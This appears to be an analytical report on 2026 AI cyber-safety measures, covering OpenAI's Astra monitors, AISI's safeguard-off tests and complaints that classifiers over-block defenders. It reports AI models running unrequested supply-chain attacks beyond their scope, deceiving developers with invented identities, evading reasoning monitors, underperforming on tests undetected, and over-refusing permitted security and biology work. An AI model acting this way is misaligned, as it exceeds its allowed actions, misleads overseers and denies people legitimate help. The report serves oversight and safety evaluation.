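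OpenAI added a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning and actions to guard against unrequested attacks. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that the monitor runs on all public use of Astra that involves tools and uses significant computing power. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may have to review a paused action before the task continues, while a task run through the API stops.

#### Staged access

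OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, the model initially went only to vetted participants in Daybreak. Other customers were annoyed at the wait. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

OpenAI also limited what the model would do. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra would help with defensive work such as secure code review but not with creating exploits, and that trusted Daybreak users would later get access to more advanced uses. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported that a small group of testers would get that access first.

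#### A monitor that the model can evade

On the day of release, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in one of its new layers, the internal monitors. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating details. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it.

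These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI found that Astra was generally less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on that reasoning being informative. The trend is a reason to expect this layer to weaken as models improve, even if OpenAI never changes the monitor.

### Testing Astra without its classifiers

OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra had much more restraint than its predecessor, Sol. The company set up decoy targets based on the Hugging Face incident and gave the models extremely hard tasks. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

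AISI then got nearly the opposite ranking from a different test. It recorded whether models in simulations carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, without being asked. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

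AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

The two results can both be right, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to stay within its task in general. OpenAI had already cautioned, in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

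#### What the 29.2% can and cannot show

The figure describes the model's behaviour without a layer that public users cannot remove. It therefore shows how much is left for the classifiers and monitor to catch, but not how often they would fail.

If the remaining layers missed 10% of these attacks, 2.9% of Astra's runs would end in a completed attack, compared with 0.6% of Sol's. To match Sol's rate, Astra's remaining layers could miss only about 2.2%. With the same outer layers, Astra would therefore be less protected than Sol in this setting, even though it is better at refusing malicious users. These miss rates are illustrative; AISI did not measure them.

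Another limitation is that Astra may have noticed the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt something similar outside a simulation, and says sandboxing and monitoring may be necessary alongside OpenAI's standard safeguards.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who approves requests without reading them could have the same effect.

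Anthropic's model behaved similarly under similar conditions, with real targets. In July, AISI tested models with open internet access and their developers' cyber classifiers switched off. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving one of the test systems. AISI later reported that Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in an incident involving real people and organisations. AISI stresses that these conditions do not reflect how the public uses frontier models, but the models' behaviour shows that training alone had not made either company's model safe to run with unrestricted tools.

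### New models in November and December

OpenAI continued to separate public models from specialised ones. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber for vetted defenders. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the model as a version of Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* says the company trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Astra had lacked that kind of restraint in AISI's simulations, though OpenAI's own test results for GPT-6 Cyber would need outside confirmation.

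OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Two weeks later, AISI published a test of both Astra versions on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and Sol succeeded in none.

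AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further differences from a real attack. No security staff defended the network, AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

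The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A jailbreak that gave access to these skills would therefore be worth more to an attacker after the November release, even if it were no easier to find. AISI counts safeguards and monitoring among the remaining barriers between such test results and real attacks.

### The case for letting defenders through

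Security professionals complained about blocked requests well before Astra's release. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading models often refused requests from many defenders. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many of Fable 5's users considered its safeguards too broad.

Chris Boehm, a field chief technology officer at the security firm Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that a powerful model barely helps the industry when only 200 organisations have it. If everyone could use it on their own code, he argued, defenders could work as fast as attackers. He noted that the number of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities had risen from about 6,500 a year to more than 48,000 over the previous decade. But Fable 5 restricted this use, so its wide release gave most defenders much less than he hoped.

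Blocking can also hurt defenders more than attackers. A company that follows the rules loses time on every false alarm, while an attacker may switch to another model. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the Amazon results supports this argument for simple tasks. The argument is less persuasive for new exploits against hardened systems, where few other models may be as good.

The developers largely accept that they block too much. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and promised to adjust them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* also makes the defenders' case, arguing that trusted defenders need advanced models before attackers use AI on a large scale. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and expanded Daybreak.

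Anthropic replied to the complaints by allowing vulnerability searches in Fable 5.1 and planning Mythos-class access for more vetted professionals. It defends the original safety margin as necessary for releasing the model's other abilities early. That tradeoff is reasonable for most customers, who rarely ask about security, but it hinders the people whose work might reduce the harm from attacks.

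Vetted access addresses part of the complaint, but it leaves out defenders who cannot pass the checks or who need help before their application is approved. Anthropic now helps more of these defenders with Fable 5.1 by letting everyone search for vulnerabilities and reserving exploit development for vetted users.

### Which layers carried the load

Fable 5 depended most on its classifiers. They handled O'Reilly's security tasks and were the layer Anthropic changed after the Amazon report. OpenAI put more effort into Astra's trained refusals, but AISI's simulations showed that OpenAI still needed protection against actions Astra took without being asked.

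A Fable 5 classifier let through requests near the edge of what it should block, and the company then lacked the user records to apply the government's coarse rule narrowly. The missing records caused most of the disruption. Astra's main documented weaknesses were found in tests that removed safeguards or pushed the model to evade them, so they don't show which layer of the public stack would fail first.

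The table compares the main changes. Days count from Fable 5's launch on 9 June unless the table gives another starting point.

| Problem | Response | Time taken | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | Suspension, then a new classifier | 19 days from suspension to return | All Fable 5 users, then programmers with harmless requests |
| Blocks on everyday biology | Rewritten rules and a retrained classifier | 59 days | Patients, students and clinicians |
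| Blocks on vulnerability searches | Permission in Fable 5.1 | 84 days | Security professionals |
| Objections to 30-day retention | Exemption for eligible businesses | 84 days | Businesses with strict privacy rules |
| Astra's possible Critical rating | Delays, stronger safeguards and staged release | Several weeks before launch | OpenAI and customers waiting for Astra |

Anthropic tightened a classifier in under three weeks but took two to three months to relax others. The suspension gave the company a strong commercial reason to tighten quickly, and wrongly relaxing a safeguard could be more dangerous than a false alarm. Still, an emergency fix that blocks too much may burden harmless users for much longer than it took to build.

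The classifiers needed repeated revision, while vetted access to the less restricted model stayed in place from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Vetting was easier to keep unchanged because it excluded nearly everyone, including most of the defenders and biologists with good reason to use the model.
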